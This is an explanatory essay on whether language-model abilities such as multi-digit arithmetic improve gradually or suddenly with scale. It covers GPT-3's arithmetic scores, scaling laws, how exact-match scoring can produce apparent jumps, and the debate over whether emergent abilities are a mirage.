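# Gradual and Sudden Capability Gains in Language Models: The Case of Multi-Digit Arithmetic and Chain-of-Thought Prompting

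## What counts as a gradual gain and what counts as a jump

A language model is a neural network that estimates which words are likely to follow a given passage. Developers have built larger and larger models since the late 2010s, and on most broad measures each has done somewhat better than the one before. But on some individual skills, small models failed almost completely, somewhat larger models failed too, and then a still larger model mostly succeeded. Multi-digit addition is the best-known case. Researchers disagree about what such cases show, partly because they dispute the evidence and partly because they use "jump" to mean several different things.

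### How a language model answers a question

A model reads and writes text in tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, or one or more digits of a number. Suppose the input is "348 + 276 =". One run of the network over this input, called a forward pass, gives a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the input and runs the network again. If each digit is its own token, writing 624 takes three forward passes, and the 6 is already in the input when the model produces the 2.

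The probabilities depend on the network's parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside it. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. The parameters start as random values, and during training an algorithm goes through a large body of text, compares the network's predictions with the tokens that actually come next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make those tokens more probable. Nobody programs in a rule for carrying the one, so a trained model that can add acquired the procedure, or some substitute for it, as a by-product of predicting text.

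The loss is the average penalty for these predictions, and lower is better. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a model that predicted perfectly would have a loss of zero.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens of text, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, estimate it as roughly 6 × N × D. Each token takes about two operations per parameter in the forward pass and four more in the backward pass, which computes the corrections. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²³ operations.

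Researchers often test a skill such as addition with few-shot prompting. They put a few solved problems in the input, followed by a new one, and the model continues the text with no change to its parameters. The usual score for arithmetic is exact match, which counts an answer as right only if every digit is right. For the sum above, the answers 625 and 9 would both score zero.

### Scaling laws

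A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss to the size of the model, the amount of data or the compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and found that, with plenty of data, the loss L followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

L = (K / N)^0.076, where K is a constant.

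Each doubling of N therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whatever the starting size. The loss fell along similar curves with more data and compute, and some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

A pure power law heads towards zero, which cannot be right for real text, since no reader could predict every next word with certainty. Hoffmann and colleagues, who developed the Chinchilla model in 2022, therefore used a formula with a floor. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found errors in the original fit, reconstructed much of the data from a published graph, and obtained

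L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366.

The formula shows diminishing returns. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter, it gives a loss of 2.53. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) supports this ratio as close to the best use of a fixed compute budget. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the data takes a hundred times the compute and lowers the loss to 2.13. Another hundredfold increase in compute, at the same ratio, lowers it to 1.96. The second step uses a hundred times as much compute as the first but lowers the loss by less than half as much. Under the formula, no amount of compute brings the loss below 1.82.

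The loss falls slowly and predictably, but individual skills may not improve in the same way. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares the situation to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than any one day. Arithmetic problems make up a tiny share of the text on which developers train and test a model, so accuracy on them can change a great deal while the average loss barely changes. The paper's leading example is three-digit addition in GPT-3. Models below 6 billion parameters were right less than 1 percent of the time, while the 175-billion-parameter model was right 80 percent of the time.

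### Four claims in one word

Someone who calls that result a jump may be making any of four claims. The claims are logically independent, or nearly so, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

In the plainest sense, a jump is a steep rise, where the score climbs a long way over a short stretch of the horizontal axis. A steep curve can still be smooth. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) gives the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the bar stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly as the typical jump passes one metre. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that exact-match scoring often has the same effect with language models, making steady improvement look sudden. *Observational Scaling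 Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) points out that a fast but smooth S-shaped rise can also look like a break when the data cover only five models spread over many orders of magnitude.

Surprise is a separate matter because it depends on what people expected. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes a case involving Word in Context, a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given a single example, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and proposed a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design at 540 billion parameters, so the developers had drawn the wrong conclusion from GPT-3's flat results. Surprise also depends on what the forecaster measures. A coach who records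 the height of every practice jump could predict roughly when the athlete will clear the hurdle, however steeply the success rate rises. And a skill can improve gradually but still surprise everyone if nobody thought to test for it.

"Jump" can also mean that a gain was far larger than the earlier trend would have produced in the same interval. This is a discontinuity, and AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures it in years. Suppose a quantity that has been growing by two units a year stands at 600, and five years later a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate and took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The result can depend on what one takes the old trend to be. AI Impacts examined the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876. The record contains eleven discontinuities of ten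 to a hundred years if one assumes linear or exponential growth, but none of more than ten years if one fits a hyperbolic curve, on which the growth rate itself keeps rising. A trend can also be very steep throughout without containing a discontinuity.

The remaining claim is that the model's internal method changed. For example, a small network might recall sums it saw in training, while a larger one does something like column addition. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, want to reserve the word "emergence" for roughly this kind of change. They ask for a simpler description of the network's internal workings that predicts its behaviour without tracking individual parameters. A plot of scores cannot provide such a description. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, go further and argue that an abrupt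 curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in this sense. This seems right, because a network could switch methods with little immediate effect on its score, and its score could rise sharply when it only becomes more reliable at the method it already uses. According to Berti and colleagues, researchers have examined the internal mechanism of only a handful of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued.

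### The choice of horizontal axis

Steepness also depends on what the horizontal axis shows. The following figures are invented. A developer trains four models, A to D, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and tests them on the same problems. The last three columns give the gain in percentage points over the previous model.

| Model | Compute (units) | Year | Score | Gain per unit of compute | Gain per tenfold compute | Gain per year |
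|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.06% | – | – | – |
| B | 10 | 1 | 0.6% | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| C | 100 | 2 | 6% | 0.06 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| D | 1,000 | 11 | 60% | 0.06 | 54 | 6.0 |

On a linear compute axis, the four points lie on a straight line and each extra unit of compute adds 0.06 of a point, which nobody would call a jump. On a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width, the same scores look flat for two models and then turn sharply upwards. This happens because a score proportional to compute C is proportional to 10^x, where x is the base-10 logarithm of C, so a straight line on the first axis becomes an exponential curve on the second. Against calendar time, the curve bends upwards at B and then continues at almost the same slope, because the developer waited nine years before training D. If D had followed C after one year, the last stretch would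 have been nine times as steep, with the same models and the same scores.

Critics have made a similar point about the published plots, most of which use a logarithmic axis. Wei gives two replies in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. First, developers increase model size by multiples (PaLM came in versions of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters), so a logarithmic axis matches the steps they take. Second, when Wei redrew GPT-3's arithmetic scores on a linear axis, a sharp rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there, though harder to read. The second reply shows a limit of the invented series, whose scores were made to rise in exact proportion to compute. Real scores may not rise this way, so changing the axis will not flatten every steep curve.

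I would be a mistake to look for the one correct axis.

 

The right horizontal axis depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to pay for a model ten times larger needs the logarithmic plot, and someone asking how long society has to prepare needs a plot against calendar time. The choice affects how steep a gain looks, though not what happens inside the network. It also affects whether people judge the gain to be discontinuous, because it influences which past trend seems natural to extend.

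### What "emergent ability" means

Researchers borrowed the word "emergence" from the study of complex systems, where it describes behaviour of a whole that is hard to work out from its parts. Wei and colleagues use it more narrowly for language models, calling an ability emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They add that one could not have predicted such an ability by extrapolating the smaller models' performance. With few-shot prompting, they write, performance typically stays close to random guessing up to some scale, then rises well above it.

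This section covers two of the four claims, steepness and surprise. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observes that the one-sentence definition contains neither. Read literally, the definition would include an ability that grew slowly across twenty model sizes. Steepness comes from the accompanying description of the curve, and surprise comes from the remark about extrapolation. That remark covers only surprise relative to a forecast made by extending the same score from smaller models. It leaves open whether the rise could have been predicted from some other measurement.

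Meeting Wei and colleagues' definition does not establish a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, because the definition involves no dates and no rate of past progress. It also does not require a change of method. Wei and colleagues describe qualitative change and compare the pattern to a phase transition, such as water freezing, but an ability can meet their definition even if no one has looked inside the model.

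An emergent ability is also always relative to a set of models and a test. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the sequence of models, the distribution of problems and the metric part of the definition. Language models don't all learn to add at the same size. On one arithmetic benchmark, Wei and colleagues place the jump at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for LaMDA, a Google model, and they note that better training data might lower such a threshold.

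### Why forecasters care

If each model is a little better than the last at some dangerous task, developers and governments can foresee the danger and prepare for it. CSET gave the example, hypothetical at the time, of a model that suddenly becomes able to find and exploit critical software flaws, which would be harder to handle than if the ability had developed predictably. Ganguli and colleagues raise the same concern about harmful abilities that smaller models lack, because tests on those smaller models may not reveal them.

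The argument also applies to more than single skills. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expects "merely very powerful" AI to come before "incredibly powerful" AI, probably by years. If he is right, the world would have time to get some experience with the weaker systems first, but a large discontinuity would remove that time.

Whether a rise gives warning depends less on how steep it is than on whether anyone can measure its early part and how much time passes before the rest. In the invented series, a tester who had seen only models A, B and C would have scores of 0.06, 0.6 and 6 percent. These scores show a tenfold gain at each step and point to about 60 percent for model D, but the skill would seem far off if the tester had recorded them only as three failures.

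## How arithmetic improved with model size, digit by digit

Three-digit addition became the standard example of a sudden skill because of an OpenAI test. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, which had about ten times as many parameters as any earlier language model of its kind, and tested whether a model trained only to predict text could pick up a task from a few examples. Arithmetic was a good test because the researchers could generate new problems that the model had probably never seen.

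### The test

The researchers trained eight models, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. The name GPT-3 usually refers to the largest. The researchers used the same amount of text for each model, so training compute rose in proportion to model size, starting at about 2 × 10²⁰ operations for the smallest.

The researchers tested the models on ten kinds of problem. Eight were addition or subtraction of numbers with two, three, four or five digits. The other two were two-digit multiplication and a composite task on three one-digit numbers, such as 6 + (4 × 8). Every model received the same 2,000 randomly generated problems of each kind. For a typical problem, "What is 556 plus 497?", only the exact answer, 1053, counted as correct. The models answered with zero, one and fifty solved examples in the input. The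 figures below are from the fifty-example condition unless otherwise stated.

About a fifth of the "three-digit" problems contain at least one number with fewer digits, because the researchers drew each number at random from 0 to 999. Similarly, one of the paper's four-digit examples is 9923 plus 617.

### A staircase of digits

The appendix of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives the accuracy of every model on every task. The table shows accuracy in percent for six of the eight models. Each arithmetic task has 2,000 problems, so the smallest possible score above zero is 0.05 percent.

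| Task | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-digit addition | 2.00 | 4.50 | 8.90 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100.0 |
| 2-digit subtraction | 1.15 | 2.70 | 7.35 | 13.6 | 52.4 | 98.9 |
| 3-digit addition | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 8.40 | 80.4 |
| 3-digit subtraction | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1.05 | 9.20 | 94.2 |
| 4-digit addition | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 25.5 |
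| 4-digit subtraction | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 26.8 |
| 5-digit addition | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 9.30 |
| 5-digit subtraction | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.90 |
| 2-digit multiplication | 1.35 | 2.85 | 4.25 | 6.10 | 7.05 | 29.2 |

With each added digit, the rise in accuracy comes at a larger model size. The 13-billion-parameter model is the first to get half of the two-digit problems right, the 175-billion-parameter model is the first to do so with three digits, and no model does so with four. The same pattern appears at lower accuracy. Accuracy on addition is close to 9 percent at 2.7 billion parameters with two digits, at 13 billion with three, and at 175 billion with five. Going from two digits to three took about five times the parameters, and going from three to five took another thirteen times. These ratios are rough because there are so few models,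 but they suggest that each added digit multiplies the number of parameters needed by a fairly regular factor.

The pattern is less clear for two-digit multiplication. A model that always answered 0 would score about 2 percent, since any product with a zero in it is zero, and the smaller models scored near that level. Accuracy rose to 7 percent at 13 billion parameters and 29 percent in the largest model. Two-digit multiplication takes up to four one-digit products and several additions, so the number of digits understates the length of the calculation. The composite task also suggests that difficulty depends on more than the number of digits. The largest model got only 21 percent of those problems right, although every number in them has a single digit.

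Most of the other tasks in the paper improved much more evenly with size. In one, the model saw a word with its letters rotated, such as "lyinevitab", and had to write "inevitably". From the smallest of the eight models to the largest, accuracy was 4.6, 9.3, 10.7, 14.5, 16.7, 21.9, 27.7 and 37.9 percent. The models were the same as in the arithmetic tests and the scoring was much the same, so requiring exact answers does not by itself produce a sudden rise.

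### How later papers read the figures

Brown and colleagues remarked on a "significant jump" between their two largest models but did not offer a general theory of it. Ganguli and colleagues did more to make the case famous. They plotted the three-digit addition scores, which were only 8 percent at 13 billion parameters but 80 percent for the largest model. They compared the curve to a hockey stick, with ability appearing suddenly after "several orders of magnitude of nothing".

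That phrase overstates both how long the flat part is and how flat it is. The 6.7-billion-parameter model is 53 times the size of the smallest model, which is less than two orders of magnitude. On three-digit subtraction, the eight models, from smallest to largest, got 1, 2, 3, 7, 13, 21, 184 and 1,884 problems right out of 2,000. Giving the most likely answer, zero, every time would get about two right on average. The gains from 3 to 21 are too small to see on a plot that runs from 0 to 100 percent.

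Wei and Tay (2022), in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, similarly wrote that GPT-3's performance on multi-digit addition stayed flat and roughly random from 100 million to 13 billion parameters. This is fair for longer sums, since the 13-billion-parameter model got only eight four-digit sums and one five-digit sum right, but it is wrong for two-digit sums, which that model already got right more than half the time.

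The catalogue by Wei and colleagues lists three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging at 2.3 × 10²² operations of training compute, and four- to five-digit problems at 3.1 × 10²³. These thresholds are the training compute of the 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter models, each the first in the series to do clearly better than its predecessors on those problems. A model at the threshold can still be unreliable, as the 13-billion-parameter model got more than nine in ten three-digit problems wrong.

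### The untested range

This experiment doesn't show where between 13 and 175 billion parameters the large gains occurred, because OpenAI reported no model in between. The larger of these two models is more than 13 times the size of the other, while the sizes of the seven smaller models increase by factors of 1.7 to 2.9. Similar spacing would have allowed three more models, at roughly 25, 47 and 91 billion parameters. The published results are consistent with accuracy on three-digit addition rising steeply but steadily across these sizes, for example from 8 percent to 26, 44, 62 and then 80 percent. They are equally consistent with accuracy staying near 10 percent until 91 billion parameters and then rising sharply.

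Results from other developers cannot simply stand in for the missing GPT-3 sizes. LaMDA's rise at 68 billion parameters lies inside the untested range, as does the openly available 20-billion-parameter model described in *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), but both models were trained on different data from GPT-3. A proper test would need intermediate models trained on GPT-3's data with its training method.

The size of the jump also depends on how many solved examples the prompt contains. With fifty examples, accuracy on three-digit sums rises from 8 percent for the 13-billion-parameter model to 80 percent for the largest model, which is the well-known result. With one example it rises from 15.4 to 65.5 percent, and with none from 1.4 to 34 percent. The gap between the two models is large in all three cases, but the smaller model scored nearly twice as high with one example as with fifty.

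### Calculating or recalling

A model could score well by remembering sums from its training text. Memorising every sum is plausible for numbers below 100, which form only 10,000 ordered pairs. It becomes a much less plausible explanation as the numbers get longer, because there are a million pairs below 1,000 and ten billion below 100,000.

Brown and colleagues checked this for three-digit problems by searching the training data for each test problem in two forms, one with a plus sign and an equals sign and one with the word "plus". They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The search would miss a restaurant bill that lists 120 and 230 and gives a total of 350, and, as described, it would miss a sum with its two numbers in the opposite order. But even if it found only one in ten of the test sums that the training text contained, the text would still have covered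 less than 9 percent of the additions, and the largest model got 80 percent right.

The researchers also noted that the model often failed to carry a 1, which they took as a sign that it was attempting the calculation. This is limited evidence, because a system that had memorised only the one-digit sums and applied them column by column would make the same mistake. But such a system could not match GPT-3's scores on shorter sums. Two random digits add up to nine or less 55 percent of the time, so an adder that never carried into the next column would get 55 percent of two-digit sums right, 30 percent of three-digit sums (0.55²), 17 percent of four-digit sums and 9 percent of five-digit sums. GPT-3 got 100, 80, 26 and 9 percent, so it must have carried correctly in most of the two- and three-digit problems that required it. The match at five digits is probably a coincidence, but it means that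 the five-digit score alone is no evidence of carrying.

Even if the model did not recall whole problems, it may not have had a general method. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) studied smaller GPT-style models whose training text could be inspected. The models were consistently more accurate on problems whose numbers occurred often in that text. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher on the most frequent tenth of numbers than on the least frequent tenth. Someone who understands column addition would not do so much worse merely because a number is rare. The finding is a correlation, though, and does not show whether common numbers help because the models remember facts about them or because they have learned to read them better.

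GPT-3 had difficulty reading numbers because its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, used a vocabulary built from common strings of characters without regard to place value. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, give the example that 710 may be a single token while 711 is not. According to the blog post *bpe blues +*, 2.0 percent of four-digit numbers stay whole, 95.7 percent split into two tokens and 2.4 percent split into three. To line up hundreds with hundreds, the model had to learn where each number was split.

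*Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* (Akyürek and Akyürek, 2022) tested how formatting affects addition in Codex, a relative of GPT-3 for writing computer code. Given three solved examples, the model added well in the format of the original GPT-3 test. It failed when commas or spaces separated the digits, although one might expect separators to help. Even writing "+" instead of "plus" lowered accuracy on seven-digit sums. So whatever procedure the model had learned depended heavily on how the problem was written.

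The clearest evidence of a systematic procedure comes from later models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split long numbers into groups of three digits starting from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. Singh and Strouse added commas in the usual places, which forced the grouping 8, 302 and 080 and kept the columns aligned. On additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, accuracy rose from 75.6 to 97.8 percent for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4 to 98.9 percent for GPT-4. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well, so familiarity with commas was not the cause. Extra tokens did not help when the grouping still ran from the left, so the gain did not come merely from more forward passes.

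Without the commas, GPT-3.5's errors were oddly regular. It was right only about 8 percent of the time when the answer had more digits than either number being added. Nearly all of its wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The number of carries made no clear difference. Singh and Strouse argue that loose matching to remembered problems would not produce such a rigid pattern, which points to a systematic but flawed algorithm. Their argument is persuasive for GPT-3.5. The same difficulty with longer answers may help explain an odd result in the GPT-3 table, where the largest model did better at three-digit subtraction than at three-digit addition, since half of all three-digit sums have four digits and differences never do. This is a guess, because GPT-3 had a different tokenizer.

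### Where the boundary moved

In 2020, GPT-3 got fewer than one in ten five-digit sums right. The March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that Singh and Strouse tested rarely failed on numbers of seven to nine digits when the numbers were written with commas. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on a broad set of number tasks and still found much lower accuracy on long inputs than on short ones. However, Gemini 3 lost almost no accuracy when it could reason at length before answering.

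Model size alone cannot explain this progress. Developers also changed the tokenizers, the training data and the way models work through a problem. One such change, in the comma experiment, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 22 percentage points without altering the model's parameters. The eight GPT-3 models are therefore better evidence about the effect of size than any comparison across generations, even though the series has a thirteenfold gap in size.

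## How steady gains per digit produce a sudden rise in the score

The exact-match rule that OpenAI used for GPT-3's sums changes the shape of the curve, and a little school mathematics shows by how much.

### From one digit to a whole answer

Let p be the per-digit accuracy, the probability that a model gets one digit of the answer right, given that it got the earlier digits right. To write a correct three-digit answer, the model has to succeed three times in a row, which happens with probability p × p × p. For an answer of n digits,

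exact match = p^n.

The multiplication holds even if errors tend to occur together, because p is the probability that a digit is right given that the earlier digits are right. Using the same p for every position in the answer is a simplification.

| Per-digit accuracy (p) | Exact match, 3 digits | 5 digits | 10 digits | Length at which success falls to one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 3 digits |
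| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 7 digits |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 14 digits |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 69 digits |

When per-digit accuracy p rises from 0.80 to 0.99, a gain of about a quarter, the exact-match score nearly doubles on three-digit answers and grows more than eightfold on ten-digit answers. In general, a small percentage gain in p raises the exact-match score on n-digit answers by about n times that percentage.

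The last column comes from setting p^n equal to one half. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(p) = ln(0.5), so

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the length at which it gets half of its answers fully right is about 0.69/(1 − p) digits when p is close to 1. Halving the error rate, 1 − p, therefore roughly doubles this length. Raising p from 0.80 to 0.90 adds between three and four digits, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 adds about 55. The same formula applies to any task whose many steps must all succeed, such as a long programming job.

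A curve over model size also depends on how p changes as models grow. Loss is the negative logarithm of probability, so a loss of L per digit means p = e^(−L), and exact match on n digits is e^(−nL). In the following invented series, every answer has five digits, and each model has ten times the parameters of the previous one and half its loss per digit.

| Parameters | Loss per digit | p | Exact match | Average number of wrong digits |
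|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 0.45 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 10 billion | 0.4 | 0.67 | 14% | 1.6 |
| 100 billion | 0.2 | 0.82 | 37% | 0.9 |
| 1,000 billion | 0.1 | 0.90 | 61% | 0.5 |

The loss falls by the same proportion with each increase in model size, and the number of wrong digits declines steadily. Exact match is close to zero for the two smallest models, then rises by about 12, 23 and 24 points over the next three. If the developer had skipped the two sizes after 1 billion parameters, the score would have jumped from 2 to 61 percent.

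I chose a generous rate of improvement for this series.

Under the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to ordinary text, a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by only about 16 percent. If the loss on sums fell at that rate, the exact-match score would rise slowly over many orders of magnitude in model size. Steady improvement can produce a curve like GPT-3's only if the loss on sums falls much faster than the average loss.

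### The mirage argument

In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues used this reasoning to dispute the claim that language models' outputs change sharply and unpredictably at certain sizes. They start from scaling laws. If the loss on each token falls smoothly as models grow, the probability of the correct token rises smoothly too. They illustrate this with a power law but say the argument does not require one. However, most of the evidence for smoothness concerns the average loss on ordinary text, so the premise needs separate support for arithmetic.

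Exact match turns a smoothly rising per-digit accuracy p into a score of p^n for an n-digit answer. Multiple-choice scoring can also make a gradual gain look sudden, because a model earns 1 if it gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. With two options, raising the probability of the right one from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score for that question from 0 to 1.

Small tests make the flat part of the curve look flatter than it is, because they can produce a score of zero where the true rate is low but rising. If p is 0.2, a model gets a five-digit answer right about once in 3,100 attempts. On a test with 2,000 problems, it would get none right about half the time, and on a test with 100 problems, it would almost always get none right.

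Finally, developers train too few large models for anyone to tell a smooth S-shaped curve from a sudden break.

A score can therefore rise sharply without any sudden change in the models. This reasoning is valid, but it doesn't establish that the famous cases happened this way. That is an empirical question, which the researchers tried to settle in three ways.

### Scoring the same answers twice

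The first tests used GPT-3, which OpenAI's public interface offered in four sizes in March 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. After seeing two solved examples, the models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers or added pairs of four-digit numbers. Exact-match scores on four- and five-digit answers showed the familiar sudden rise.

The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Under the simple formula, the expected distance is about n × (1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. The measured distance shrank smoothly with model size. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Sanmi Koyejo, the senior researcher, described the approach as measuring how well a model predicts the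 first digit, then the second, then the third.

They also generated more test problems and found that every model, even the smallest, did better than chance when scored by exact match. This fits the small early gains in OpenAI's counts for three-digit subtraction.

The evidence for a smooth curve is weaker than the evidence for early progress. Four rising points can fit many different curves, and the jump here falls between the two largest models, which differ in size by a factor of 26. Berti and colleagues also object to the logarithmic vertical axis in the plot of the larger test, where a rise from under 10 percent to nearly 100 percent takes up no more space than a rise from 1 to 10 percent. They reasonably ask why the rise to nearly 100 percent should not count as a significant jump.

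### A survey of metrics

The second line of evidence came from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that if sudden gains came from the models themselves, they should appear under all sensible metrics. They gave each combination of task, metric and model family an "emergence score", the difference between the best and worst results divided by the median change from one model size to the next. At most five of the 39 metrics showed possible emergence. Two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases in a separate list of emergent abilities that Wei had annotated by hand.

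How much the 92 percent figure proves depends on the threshold for emergence. According to Berti and colleagues, the survey required a score above 100, which they consider too strict. They give the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. Dividing the range of 85 points by the median step of 10 gives an emergence score of only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. GPT-3's subtraction results would have passed easily, since its eight counts on three-digit problems run from 1 to 1,884 with a median step of 6, which gives a score of about 314. The 92 percent figure also needs to be compared with how often BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics. If nearly all tasks used them, nearly all emergent abilities would appear under them whatever the cause.

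For a more direct test, the researchers took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models improved suddenly under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score. In its simplest form, this is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave to the right answer, so it registers a shift from 0.30 to 0.45 that multiple-choice grade may miss. The sudden rises disappeared, but this result does not seem to hold generally. Berti and colleagues describe a later experiment in which Du and colleagues tested models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and still found jumps on two large multiple-choice tests under the Brier score.

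### Making jumps on purpose

The third test used image-processing networks, in which the researchers knew of no reports of sudden new abilities. They trained small networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead scored the same networks by the share of images whose error fell below a fixed cutoff, the skill appeared to emerge suddenly.

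Two further experiments applied a scoring rule like exact match to networks that classified handwritten characters. Larger networks were steadily better at classifying single images. But when the researchers gave credit only if a network classified every image in a group correctly, the score stayed low and then rose sharply as the networks grew, much like the published curves for language models.

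These experiments show that a metric alone can create the appearance of emergence, but they cannot show that the metric was the cause in GPT-3. The paper's limitations section says that language models may still have emergent abilities and that only some of the earlier claims appear to be mirages.

### Does partial credit measure the right thing?

Wei accepts that some sudden rises look smooth under a metric that gives partial credit, but argues that they still matter. If someone asks a chatbot for 15 + 23, an answer of 37 may be closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but it is still useless to them. Any rule for awarding partial credit would also be arbitrary.

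Token edit distance can misrepresent the size of an arithmetic error. Berti and colleagues point out that if a model answers 2724 instead of 9724, it is only one edit from the correct answer, assuming one token per digit, but is off by 7,000. Conversely, an answer of 999 instead of 1000 is off by one but takes four edits to correct. On a word-unscrambling task, *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that edit distance correlated poorly with exact match and barely separated easy questions from hard ones.

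Defenders of partial credit can reply that they want to find out whether the model changed abruptly, not to propose a better calculator test. A metric can be useful for that purpose even if no user would care about it. I think both sides are right, because they are answering different questions.

A sudden rise in exact match means that a model has suddenly become more useful, and anyone who plans around what models can do has to account for that, but it is poor evidence that the network itself changed suddenly.

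### Smooth in hindsight

A smooth metric would matter a lot if it let researchers forecast sudden rises in the score. Wei agrees, but says nobody had convincingly shown this at the time. In the 2022 catalogue of emergent abilities, Wei and colleagues had already measured the loss of LaMDA models on six BIG-bench tasks. On all six, the loss improved among models of up to 27 billion parameters while the ordinary scores stayed close to chance, but the researchers could not tell from the loss where the scores would begin to rise. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly complained to Quanta Magazine that the mirage paper does not explain how to predict when a metric will improve abruptly, so the abilities remain unpredictable in that sense.

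The formula can help forecast scores on addition. A forecaster could extend the trend in per-digit accuracy, p, from small models and raise the result to the power n, the number of digits in the answer. But this magnifies any error in p. If the forecaster expects a p of 0.90 and the next model reaches 0.95, the forecast score on ten-digit answers is 35 percent and the actual score is 60 percent.

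Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict from scale. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined this problem across five model families and twelve tests. On one science test, the logarithm of the probability of the right answer correlated strongly with training compute for about 90 percent of the questions. When the researchers counted only the probability assigned to the listed options, that share fell to 40 percent. Scores depend on how much probability goes to each wrong option, and that fluctuates as models grow. Switching to the Brier score did not solve the problem. This qualifies the earlier LaMDA result, since a metric can smooth a curve without making it predictable.

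Later methods have done better in some cases. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites PassUntil, an evaluation that measures very low success rates finely enough that results from small models could be used to predict the chance of solving individual problems. Schaeffer's reassurance in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) that people should be able to see artificial general intelligence coming goes well beyond what the experiments tested.

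### Tasks that keep a kink

The metric does not explain every sudden rise, because some abrupt changes remain under a smooth measure. Wei gives the example of phonetic transliteration, in which a model converts text to or from the International Phonetic Alphabet. The loss on this task has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. Loss has no threshold and does not depend on getting a complete answer right, so the formula p^n cannot have produced the kink.

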